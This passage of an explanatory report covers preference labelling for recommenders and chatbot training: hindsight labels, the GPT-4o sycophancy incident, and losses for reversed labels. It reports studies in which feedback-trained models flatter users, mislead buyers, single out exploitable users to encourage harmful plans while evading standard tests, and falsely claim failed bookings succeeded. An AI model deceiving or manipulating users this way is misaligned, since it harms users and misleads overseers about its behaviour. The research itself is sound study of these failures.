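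In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants said how likely they would be to read each of 42 articles now or save it for later. The researchers then recommended one of ten other articles, chosen at random for some participants and according to predicted actual or ideal preferences for the rest. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom actual and ideal preferences would have led to different recommendations. For example, ideal preferences were more likely to lead to an article of personal finance tips, and actual preferences to a story about a paternity scandal.

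Participants could choose to read the recommended article or one picked at random from the ten. Whatever they chose, they then had to read the recommended article, so the results don't depend on who was willing to read it. All the ratings in the table are on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
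| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt that the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt that the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

A company that judged the two recommenders by clicks, or by how much users said they enjoyed the article, would choose the one based on actual preferences. A company that asked users whether their time was well spent would choose the other. The form of the question therefore matters in surveys about content, as it does in preference labels.

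The effects may be smaller in a real feed. Khambatta and colleagues picked the ten articles partly because they produced large gaps between actual and ideal preferences. Each person also received only one recommendation. The small difference in willingness to use the service again doesn't show whether people would still use it a month later, when a rival app might be offering them scandal stories.

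In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm had selected for each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

Overall, users rated the algorithm's selections slightly higher than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower. In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had increased the time people spent on the platform, as Milli and colleagues point out. So for political tweets, more engagement did not mean people got more of what they said they wanted.

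The algorithm also selected tweets with more anger and more hostility towards the other political side. Both decreased when Milli and colleagues instead ranked each person's tweets by stated preference. The gap between engagement and stated preference thus seems to depend on the kind of content, which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison of chips and salad. A company might be able to rely on engagement for cookery videos but not for political arguments.

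### Aspirational answers

One objection to these findings is that, when surveyed, people may report what they would like to be true of themselves. Someone who says they ideally want to read about personal finance might be describing an admirable person rather than a goal they hold. The objection applies especially to Khambatta and colleagues, because they used people's own reports both to train the recommender and to measure most of its effects, including a hypothetical willingness to pay. Someone who thinks they should read about personal finance may give an article on it a high ideal rating and then, for the same reason, say that it made them better off.

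Some of the results are hard to explain this way. People who read the ideal recommendation said they enjoyed it less, although anyone trying to make a good impression could have claimed to love it. They also answered after reading the article, when they could have found it a waste of time. And the benefits didn't depend significantly on whether they had chosen to read the article or had to.

The stated preferences in the Twitter study were not especially admirable. Ranking by stated preference reduced hostility mainly by removing attacks on the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side remained about as common. It also showed people fewer tweets from their political opponents. Participants who wanted to appear fair-minded would probably have given different answers. However, Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person to rank, and people might have welcomed more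 civil tweets from the other side if any had been available.

If people stated values only for show, those values might also have little connection with what they do. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared stated values with behavior for 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. Participants reported their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and a language model identified the values expressed in the posts in their feeds. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings of values matched perfectly, and −1 that they were opposites.

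People's stated values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm amplified. Their likes and reposts also matched their stated values, but their replies did not, with correlations of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply in order to argue, and that the algorithm then shows them more of what they argued with. They cite code that Twitter released in 2023, in which a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

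This suggests that some kinds of engagement are better evidence of people's values than others, and that a company could improve its data without surveys by giving replies less weight. But the study is observational, so it can't show that the replies caused the mismatch, and its data on individual engagement come from only 149 people. Follows and reposts are visible to other people, so they may also be partly for show.

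The screen-time limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues are stronger evidence against the objection. Participants who only wanted to seem self-disciplined could have said that they used their phones too much and carried on as before, but the option to set limits reduced their screen time. The result shows that many people will act on the goal of using social media less if they have a practical way to do so, though it doesn't show that every stated goal is sincere.

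Companies might also avoid the problem by observing behaviour for longer. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests that this could shift algorithms from what people want in the moment towards what they think they should do. A person who returns to an educational channel every week for a year gives better evidence of its value than someone who watches one extra video tonight. But paying people to use social media less had lasting effects, which suggests that people also return out of habit, so even a year of visits may not show that they are glad to be there.

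## Immediate approval and later judgment in chatbot training

Chatbot developers usually ask users to rate an answer right after reading it. If the answer was advice about a purchase, an exam or a quarrel, the user hasn't acted on it yet and can't know how it will turn out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that immediate ratings can mislead when the consequences come later, or depend on facts that emerge only after the user follows the advice.

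An answer can get a high early rating by promising a good result, since people who don't yet know the result can only rate what they expect. It can also get one by agreeing with the user, which is pleasant to read whether or not the user is right. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

### Missing information and present bias

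Missing information and present bias can lead to the same label. Suppose again that the solution is worth 4 on the evening before the deadline and the hint is worth 6 at the exam. One student thinks that reading a solution teaches almost as much as working from a hint, so they value the hint at only 3 and choose the solution. Another student knows that the hint is worth 6 but has a β of 0.5, so they discount it to 3 and also choose the solution. Explaining how much the hint would help changes the mistaken student's choice but not the present-biased student's, because the present-biased student already knew.

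If the developer waits until after the exam, both students will probably prefer the hint, the mistaken student because they have learned something and the present-biased student because neither benefit is immediate any more. The developer therefore can't tell from a late label whether a student lacked information or was present-biased. To find out, the developer could show students their likely exam results on the evening itself and ask for the label then. Those who switch to the hint had lacked information. Those who still choose the solution, but prefer the hint when asked a week earlier or later, are probably present-biased.

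A developer can deal with missing information by correcting the false belief, or by collecting the label once the student knows the outcome. With present bias, the student has two informed preferences that conflict, and the developer has to decide which should count.

### Labels given after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*), a remedy for missing information, mainly on a shopping task.

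In one example, a buyer needs an 8K television and wants to pay as little as possible. Option A costs $1,860 and has 8K, option B costs $1,010 and its listing doesn't specify the resolution, and option C costs $1,438 and has 8K. The chatbot can read these details, but the buyer has to ask for them. Liang and colleagues score the purchase by what they call true utility. An unsuitable item scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable item scores the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so C scores 1 and A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

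They collected labels from simulated buyers in three steps:

1. A language model playing the buyer talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model acting as a simulator reveals the result, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.
3. The simulated buyer says which shop gave the better service.

The usual method leaves out the second step. Suppose one shop's chatbot wrongly says that B has 8K, while the other's correctly recommends C. Without the second step, the buyer prefers the first shop because they believe they saved $428 there, but with it they learn that the television is unsuitable and prefer the other shop. Adding the step reverses the label and leaves the rest of the training unchanged, whether the labels are used to train a reward model for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, or used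 directly in DPO.

Liang and colleagues used 10,000 training labels for each task. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta. A larger Meta model played the buyer and simulated the outcomes. Both measures range from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate labels | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight labels | 0.35 | 0.18 |
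| PPO, immediate labels | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight labels | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Since no purchase scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the simulated buyers bought something unsuitable, yet the buyers were almost perfectly satisfied. A company choosing among the four chatbots by satisfaction would have released the one that misled the most buyers.

Hindsight labels help because the chatbot can raise a buyer's expectations by exaggerating, but it can't change the simulated television. Even an inaccurate simulator can remove the reward for exaggeration, as long as it doesn't base its predictions on the chatbot's claims.

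Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people recruited online. They had used DPO to train one version on immediate labels and the other on hindsight labels. Each participant received a requirement for an item, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep or return the item.

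| Outcome | Immediate labels | Hindsight labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so a developer who stopped there would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot.

The television's benefits all arrive at the same time, so the task involves little present bias, and the results don't show whether hindsight labels would help with that bias. The task is also unusually easy to check. Buyers learned in hindsight nearly the same thing that true utility measures, and a developer with the product details could compare them with the chatbot's claims without asking any buyer. Hindsight labels would be more useful for advice about exams or friendships, where there are no such details to check against, but the outcomes there take longer to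 appear.

Liang and colleagues calculate how much a label can miss if the rater sees only the first N steps of what follows. If rewards at each step vary within a range of R and each further step reduces a reward's weight by a factor of γ, the comparison between two outputs can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ).

With R = 1 and steps of one day, the possible error when γ is 0.9 is 4.3 after a week and 0.38 after 30 days, compared with a largest possible difference of 10 over the whole future. When γ is 0.99, the possible error is still 73 out of 100 after 30 days. For someone who cares about the distant future, a developer would have to wait many months or trust a simulation that covers those months. The result also assumes that people label according to the Bradley-Terry model and discount exponentially, which excludes present bias.

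### Learning which users to mislead

Unlike the simulated shoppers, real users differ in how easily a chatbot can please them with bad advice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues examined what happens when only some users reward harmful answers. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, who asked for emotional support, help with bookings, advice on risky choices, or opinions on politics.

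When every simulated user gave ratings that a model could exploit, models that had already had safety training began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of further training. Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of users exploitable in the emotional-support conversations. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

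Such selective behaviour is hard to detect. If 2 per cent of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of containing none. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with users of whom 2 per cent were exploitable scored about the same as the original model. Paid raters offer some protection, because a model normally has no information about who will judge its answer and so can't tailor the answer to that person.

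In the booking conversations, the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. This is a clear case of missing information, which a rating collected at the airport would have corrected. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped making the false claims but learned to talk users out of booking, which also avoided admitting the error.

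No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues designed the exploitable users themselves, so the study doesn't measure how many people would reward harmful answers in practice. It does show that a model can learn to identify such users during training even if there are few of them. A few months later, a developer with hundreds of millions of users added user ratings to its training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

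On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

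OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

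A small change in weights can produce such an effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If its share falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by about 7. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights, so the example shows only how the mechanism could work.

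Before the release, OpenAI's usual tests of the model's abilities and behaviour gave generally good results. A small number of users also tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they mostly worried about its tone and style. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

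The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had helped cause the problem. If people tend to approve of flattery when they read it, a model that has learned to flatter from their ratings will also do well in a test that uses such ratings.

OpenAI's first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, came on 29 April. It said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The same announcement promised to revise the training methods and instructions that affect sycophancy. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI added that it would:

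- test for sycophancy before each release
- treat problems with personality, honesty and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to the impressions of expert testers
- let some users try new versions early and comment on them.

OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up data. It said the signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can fail. None of the announced changes involved asking users about an answer after they had acted on it.

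### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

OpenAI's accounts don't show whether the flattery changed what users did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models took the user's side. Some questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers selected 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged that the poster behaved badly. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure may differ for current ones.

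In the first two experiments, participants imagined that they had written such a post and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. Supportive replies raised their belief that they were in the right by 62 per cent in one experiment and 43 per cent in the other, and lowered their willingness to apologise or make amends by 28 and 21 per cent. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent of those who had read a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the rest.

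In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. Those who talked to the supportive chatbot were 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends.

Participants in all three experiments rated the supportive replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher and said they were more likely to return for similar advice. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

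Participants don't seem to have knowingly given up accuracy for comfort. Many described the supportive chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that such descriptions were about as common for the critical one. This looks more like missing information than present bias. But in the second experiment, participants rated a reply lower when told that an AI system had written it than when they thought a person had, and the reply still affected their judgment of the dispute just as much. They may have needed to know instead that the chatbot would have agreed with almost anyone.

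The experiments don't show how much of the difference comes from flattery. The critical chatbot in the third experiment had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it may have made some participants too hard on themselves. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right to refuse to apologise. Participants answered all the questions straight after the conversation, so the experiments can't show whether they later came to think the supportive advice was worse, as outsiders might.

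*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in real conversations that could have distorted a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users tended to rate these conversations favourably, but ratings were lower where there were signs that the user's value judgments or actions had actually been distorted. This hints that approval may fade when the consequences appear. However, the signs often included the user expressing regret, so it isn't surprising that the same users were unhappy with the conversation.

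### Problems with later judgments

Later judgments have errors of their own, and some of them would survive even if developers could collect such judgments cheaply.

The quality of a simulated outcome depends on the simulator. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the small chatbot's own model, true utility under PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate labels. In a comparison with real people across ten shopping scenarios, their simulated buyer chose the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. But it is much easier to predict whether a television will meet a written requirement than how a friendship will be a month after an apology. A simulator that was consistently too optimistic about confronting friends would train a chatbot to recommend confrontation.

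People also judge the outcome of their choice without seeing the alternatives they missed. In another of Liang and colleagues' examples, a buyer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one at $770 and one at $950. The chatbot trained on hindsight labels mentioned only the $950 model, and the buyer took it. The buyer would later find that the racks were adjustable and have no reason to complain, despite having paid $180 too much. Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots with full hindsight, in which the rater sees all the relevant information, but people outside a simulation rarely have all of it.

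Knowing the outcome can distort a judgment as well as inform it. People who learn how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. Suppose a chatbot recommends a train journey with a tight connection. The connection works 80 per cent of the time and saves 30 minutes, and travellers who miss it lose an hour, so the advice saves 12 minutes on average. Luck alone does little harm, because it averages out over many labels. But if people who miss the train think the chatbot should have known, they may rate the advice as though they had lost two and a half hours. The average saving implied by the ratings then falls to 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 150 = −6 minutes, and the chatbot learns to recommend the slower train.

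People also adapt to results. A student who relied on a chatbot's full solutions, failed the exam and dropped maths may be content with their new subject a year later and see nothing wrong with the help they got. Their contentment doesn't show that the full solutions were better for them than hints would have been. Asking sooner would reduce the effect of adaptation but would miss consequences that take a year to appear.

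Many users will never answer a later question. Suppose 1,000 people follow a piece of advice and 600 regret it. A month later, half of the satisfied users reply to a survey, but only a tenth of those with regrets do, because most have stopped using the chatbot. The developer receives 200 favourable answers and 60 unfavourable ones, so satisfaction appears to be 77 per cent when it is 40 per cent. Paying a random sample of users to reply would reduce the gap, though it would cost more than a thumbs-up button.

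The hardest error to remove comes from the chatbot's own influence. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded that they were right in a quarrel with a friend may still think so a month later, and may blame the friend for the end of the friendship. They would then endorse the advice that caused the damage. Simulating the outcome doesn't solve this, because the chatbot has changed how the person judges it. Williams and colleagues built a version of this problem into their simulations of risky choices. Users who followed bad advice had a pleasant experience at first and then rated the chatbot more highly, and the models learned to push users towards the risk. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, but it shows that a model can learn to exploit later ratings as well as immediate ones.

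Liang and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the buyer's requirement before the conversation began, so nothing the chatbot said could change what counted as success. A developer could similarly ask a student at the start of term what they wanted from the course, and later ask for facts, such as whether they could solve a new problem unaided, rather than another rating. But the student might change their goal during the term for good reasons, and the developer would then be holding them to the old one.

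## Training losses that allow for reversed labels

A developer can keep every label and change the training loss to allow for some of them being reversed. Unlike asking users for a later judgment, this can be applied to labels the developer already has. These methods start from an assumed flip rate, e, and differ in how they use it.

### Smoothing and correcting the loss

In the earlier example, reversing one label in five turned a 90 to 10 split between two outputs into 74 to 26 and cut the fitted gap from 2.2 to 1.05.

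A smoothed loss treats each label as probably right. It combines the ordinary loss L on the observed label with the loss on its reverse:

smoothed loss = (1 − e) × L(observed) + e × L(reverse).

Eric Mitchell, a co-inventor of DPO, proposed this version of its loss in 2023. If e is 0.2 and the model scores the labelled winner 1 point above the loser, the ordinary loss is 0.31 on the observed label and 1.31 on its reverse. The smoothed loss is then 0.8 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 1.31 = 0.51.

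Smoothing stops the model from becoming too sure of any one label. With e at 0.2, the loss on a single label is lowest when the model gives that label an 80 per cent chance, and it rises if the model becomes more confident. This limits the harm from memorising a reversed label, but it doesn't undo the reversals. With 74 labels for A and 26 for B, the smoothed loss fits 0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 26, or about 64 per cent, which is further from 90 per cent than the 74 per cent the ordinary loss fits.

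Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it, and rescale the result:

corrected loss = ((1 − e) × L(observed) − e × L(reverse)) / (1 − 2e).

With the same numbers, if the model has the order right, the corrected loss is about −0.02 for a correct label and 1.65 for a reversed one. The negative loss compensates for the reversed labels. Weighted at 80 and 20 per cent, the two losses average 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss on a correct label. For the pair as a whole, the corrected loss fits (74 − 20)/0.6 = 90 per cent.

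| Loss, with e = 0.2 | Value at a margin of 1 | Fitted preference for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.31 | 74% | 1.05 |
| Smoothed | 0.51 | 64% | 0.59 |
| Corrected | −0.02 | 90% | 2.20 |

### Why the corrected loss is unstable

The corrected loss is right on average, but it varies more from label to label. In the example, its two possible values are 1.67 apart, compared with 1 for the ordinary loss. The correction multiplies this spread by 1/(1 − 2e), which is 5 at a flip rate of 40 per cent. For a simplified type of language model, Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that training needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would if none were reversed. That is 2.8 times as many at 20 per cent and 25 times as many at 40 per cent, and the number grows without limit as the flip rate approaches 50 per cent.

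Real datasets make this worse because they usually have one label per pair. As a model learns to fit a label, the ordinary loss approaches zero and the label has less effect on training. The corrected loss has no lower limit. With e at 0.2, it eventually falls by a third of a point for every extra point in the gap, so a model that memorises its training data can keep lowering the loss by widening every gap, including those for reversed labels. Correct labels outnumber reversed ones, so training still moves in the right direction on average. Chowdhury and colleagues keep the variance finite by assuming that the scores are bounded. In practice, the developer may need to stop training early.

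They tested the corrected loss on film reviews. A small language model, GPT-2 large, continued the openings of real reviews, and a program that rates sentiment chose the more positive continuation as the true preference. They then reversed each of 10,000 training labels with a probability of 40 per cent. The table shows the average sentiment score of the trained models' reviews, where higher is better.

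| Loss | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no reversed labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Smoothed | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Corrected | 0.99 | 0.94 |

These artificial reversals were exactly the kind the corrected loss assumes. The researchers had also removed pairs with nearly equal sentiment from the test.

A second test, on HH-RLHF, used the labels as Anthropic had collected them. The true flip rate was unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent and found that 10 gave the best accuracy. With Llama-2-7B, and with GPT-4 as the judge, the corrected loss improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 51 per cent over the starting model, compared with 46 per cent for ordinary DPO and 39 per cent for the smoothed loss. This test is better evidence than the first that the method helps with real errors. But the researchers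 chose the rate by measuring accuracy against labels from the same dataset, so they would not have noticed a mistake that most raters shared.

### When most labels reverse the preference

Raters are more likely to share a mistake when one of the outputs is tempting. Suppose that every student would, on reflection, prefer the hint, but that only 40 per cent of the labels they give the evening before a deadline favour it over the full solution. Correcting for a flip rate of 20 per cent gives the hint a share of (40 − 20)/0.6 = 33 per cent, which is further from the true share of 100 per cent. Smoothing at the same rate gives 44 per cent. With any assumed rate below one half, smoothing moves a share towards 50 per cent and correction moves it away, but neither moves it past 50 per cent.

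Training can then enlarge the mistake. If a model starts out writing solutions and hints equally often and the penalty weight β is 0.1, training on the uncorrected labels would lead it to write 58 solutions for every hint. Training with the correction would lead it to write about 1,000.

The correction can fail on every comparison even if the developer's 20 per cent is the correct average. If a fifth of comparisons are tempting and have a flip rate of 60 per cent, while the rest have a rate of 10 per cent, the overall rate is 20 per cent, which is wrong for both groups. Among the rest, a preference that everyone shares shows up in 90 per cent of labels, and the formula turns this into 117 per cent. No score gap can produce a share above 100 per cent, so the gap keeps growing for as long as training continues.

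If the developer knew that 60 per cent of labels on tempting comparisons were reversed, the same arithmetic would give the right answer, since (40 − 60)/(1 − 1.2) = 100. But the developer can't work out that rate from the labels alone. The hint would get a 40 per cent share if everyone preferred it and 60 per cent of labels were reversed, or if everyone preferred the solution and 40 per cent were reversed. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, and the developer needs an assumption from outside the data to settle it. A developer who calls the evening's labels reversed is already assuming that the student's reflective preference is the true one.

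### Flip rates that vary with the comparison

A loss can give each comparison its own flip rate. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, put the rate inside the logarithm:

loss = −log((1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)),

where p is the model's probability for the observed label before any reversal. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers works in a similar way. With a constant e of 0.2, this loss also recovers the 90 per cent from the 74 to 26 split. It never falls below 0.22, so the model can't lower it forever by widening the gaps.

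Xu and colleagues estimate e for each comparison from the two answers' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and the scores that DPO implies for them. For each measure, they use the average of the two answers' values and the difference between them. If the estimate is 0.5, the label has no effect on training. If it is above 0.5, the label counts as a label for the other answer, so the method can reverse a preference when most of the labels are wrong.

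To get around the ambiguity, the method relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. The language model first trains for a while, and its predictions then help to fit the flip rates. After that, updates alternate between the model and the flip rates. If most labels favour the more accurate answer, but labels on very long answers favour the less accurate one, the method can infer that people misjudge long answers. In one test with 20 per cent of labels reversed, accuracy was between 97 and 99 per cent with the initial training and between 77 and 85 per cent without it.

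The table shows how often a small model, Pythia-1B, ranked test pairs correctly after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset that a language model labelled.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Smoothed | Corrected | Varying flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With 40 per cent of labels reversed, the corrected loss did worse than guessing. It had worked with the same share reversed in the film reviews, but those reversals were random, whereas Xu and colleagues concentrated theirs on pairs with particular features. With 40 per cent reversed, the varying rate also raised the accuracy of two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B from 65.0 to 78.9 per cent and Mistral-7B from 62.1 to 78.5 per cent.

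These large gains rest on artificial reversals that suited the method. Xu and colleagues generated them with the same kind of formula that their method uses to estimate flip rates, and reversed every label that scored high enough. They did make the task harder by letting the method use only the length of the answers. When they added no reversals, the varying rate improved accuracy by 2.3 points over the best rival, but the trained model's answers were no better than those from ordinary DPO, beating the starting model's answers 66.9 per cent of the time compared with 67.0 per cent.

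The method's features describe the two answers but not which one the rater chose, so the estimated reversal rate is the same in both directions. This treats a student who wants the hint as being as likely to be recorded as wanting the solution as the reverse, whereas present bias shifts labels only towards the immediate benefit. The features also leave out when the rater gave the label, so they can't distinguish the evening before a deadline from a week earlier.

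### Weights for individual tokens

Even when a label is wrong, parts of the answers may be worth learning from. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, give the example of a chatbot that names Sydney as the capital of Australia "as it is the largest city". The answer is wrong, but the remark about the city's size is true. DPO calculates a gap by adding up contributions from individual tokens (words or parts of words), but it treats the answer as a unit. PORT gives each position in the answers its own weight in that sum.

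Zhu and colleagues first derive an upper limit on how far reversed labels can push training off course. The weights that minimise this limit are smaller for tokens that have a large effect on training and are in pairs with a high flip rate. Nobody knows the flip rates, and measuring each token's effect is expensive, so PORT uses a substitute. It ranks all the tokens in a batch from 0 to 1 by how probable the language model finds them, then compares the preferred and rejected answers position by position:

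weight = 1.5 × exp(−0.3 × (rejected token's rank − preferred token's rank)).

If the rejected token ranks at 0.9 and the preferred one at 0.2, the weight is 1.22. With the ranks swapped, it is 1.85. (The paper's overview diagram omits the minus sign, but the derivation requires it.) The adjustments are mild, since the largest possible weight is only 1.8 times the smallest. The substitute is also rough, since its correlation with the quantity it stands for was 0.45, and tokens at the same position may be barely related once two answers diverge.

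PORT nevertheless did well in tests with artificial reversals. Zhu and colleagues reversed 30 per cent of the labels on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing chatbots. Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 67.6 per cent with PORT, 62.1 per cent with the corrected loss and 56.8 per cent with ordinary DPO. With Qwen3-4B, a newer model, PORT did no better than a method that selects which examples to train on (53.6 against 53.8 per cent). On HH-RLHF, when the share of reversed labels rose from 20 to 40 per cent, safe answers fell from 45 to 38 per cent with DPO, but only from 56 to 53 per cent with PORT.

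In some of the tests on HH-RLHF, labels were reversed more often for close comparisons, which is more realistic than a constant rate. PORT still did best, with 49 per cent safe answers compared with 38 per cent for DPO. But no comparison in these tests had more than an even chance of reversal, so they don't cover outputs tempting enough to reverse most labels. PORT might do harm in such cases, because it gives less weight to labels that favour outputs the language model is unlikely to produce. If the model usually writes full solutions, PORT may treat a student's sincere preference for a hint as noise.

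### How much noise real datasets contain

A developer who uses any of these losses needs some idea of how many labels are wrong. Published estimates vary widely, partly because "noise" can refer to many different problems. *RE-PO*, for example, lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or hostile feedback.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets using Cleanlab, a program that uses a trained model's predictions to flag labels that may be wrong.

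| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

People labelled both HelpSteer and HH-RLHF, yet the estimate for HH-RLHF is 11 times as high. The gap is probably due at least partly to the format of the labels. Pan and colleagues work with labels on single answers rather than pairs. Their count for HH-RLHF is 321,600, exactly twice the number of pairs that Wu used, so they seem to have split each pair into one answer marked good and one marked bad. But an answer can lose a comparison and still be good, so Cleanlab may flag its "bad" label even though the rater chose correctly. HelpSteer's labels suit this format better because they include a helpfulness rating for each answer.

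*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) separates low-quality data from pairs in the wrong order. The flips that the losses above assume are only pairs in the wrong order, which flags on single answers don't measure directly. Some flags may also show only that a label is hard to predict. A model that couldn't predict the labels in SHP at all would disagree with about half of them, which is close to the 47.8 per cent that Cleanlab flagged.

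Other estimates for HH-RLHF are much lower. Wu put its share of wrong labels at 10 to 15 per cent. Chowdhury and colleagues got their best result when they assumed a share of 10 per cent, though that was the lowest value they tried. Zhu and colleagues cite a range of 20 to 40 per cent for commonly used datasets. Counting every disagreement between raters as an error would give about 16 per cent for InstructGPT, but some of those disagreements are differences of taste.

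Researchers add their own reversals partly because real flip rates are uncertain. Pan and colleagues also did this, treating the three datasets with the fewest flags as nearly clean. Researchers who add reversals know which labels are wrong, but they also decide what the errors look like.

Asking each question twice would measure errors more directly. If each answer has an independent chance e of being reversed, a person will contradict themselves with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 32 per cent when e is 0.2. But the probability is 48 per cent whether e is 0.4 or 0.6, so repetition can't show whether most of the labels are wrong. Asking both times on the same evening would also miss present bias.

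## Filtering and reweighting labels, and what this does to the result

A developer who trusts some labels more than others can let them count for more. Training then minimises a weighted sum,

total loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ,

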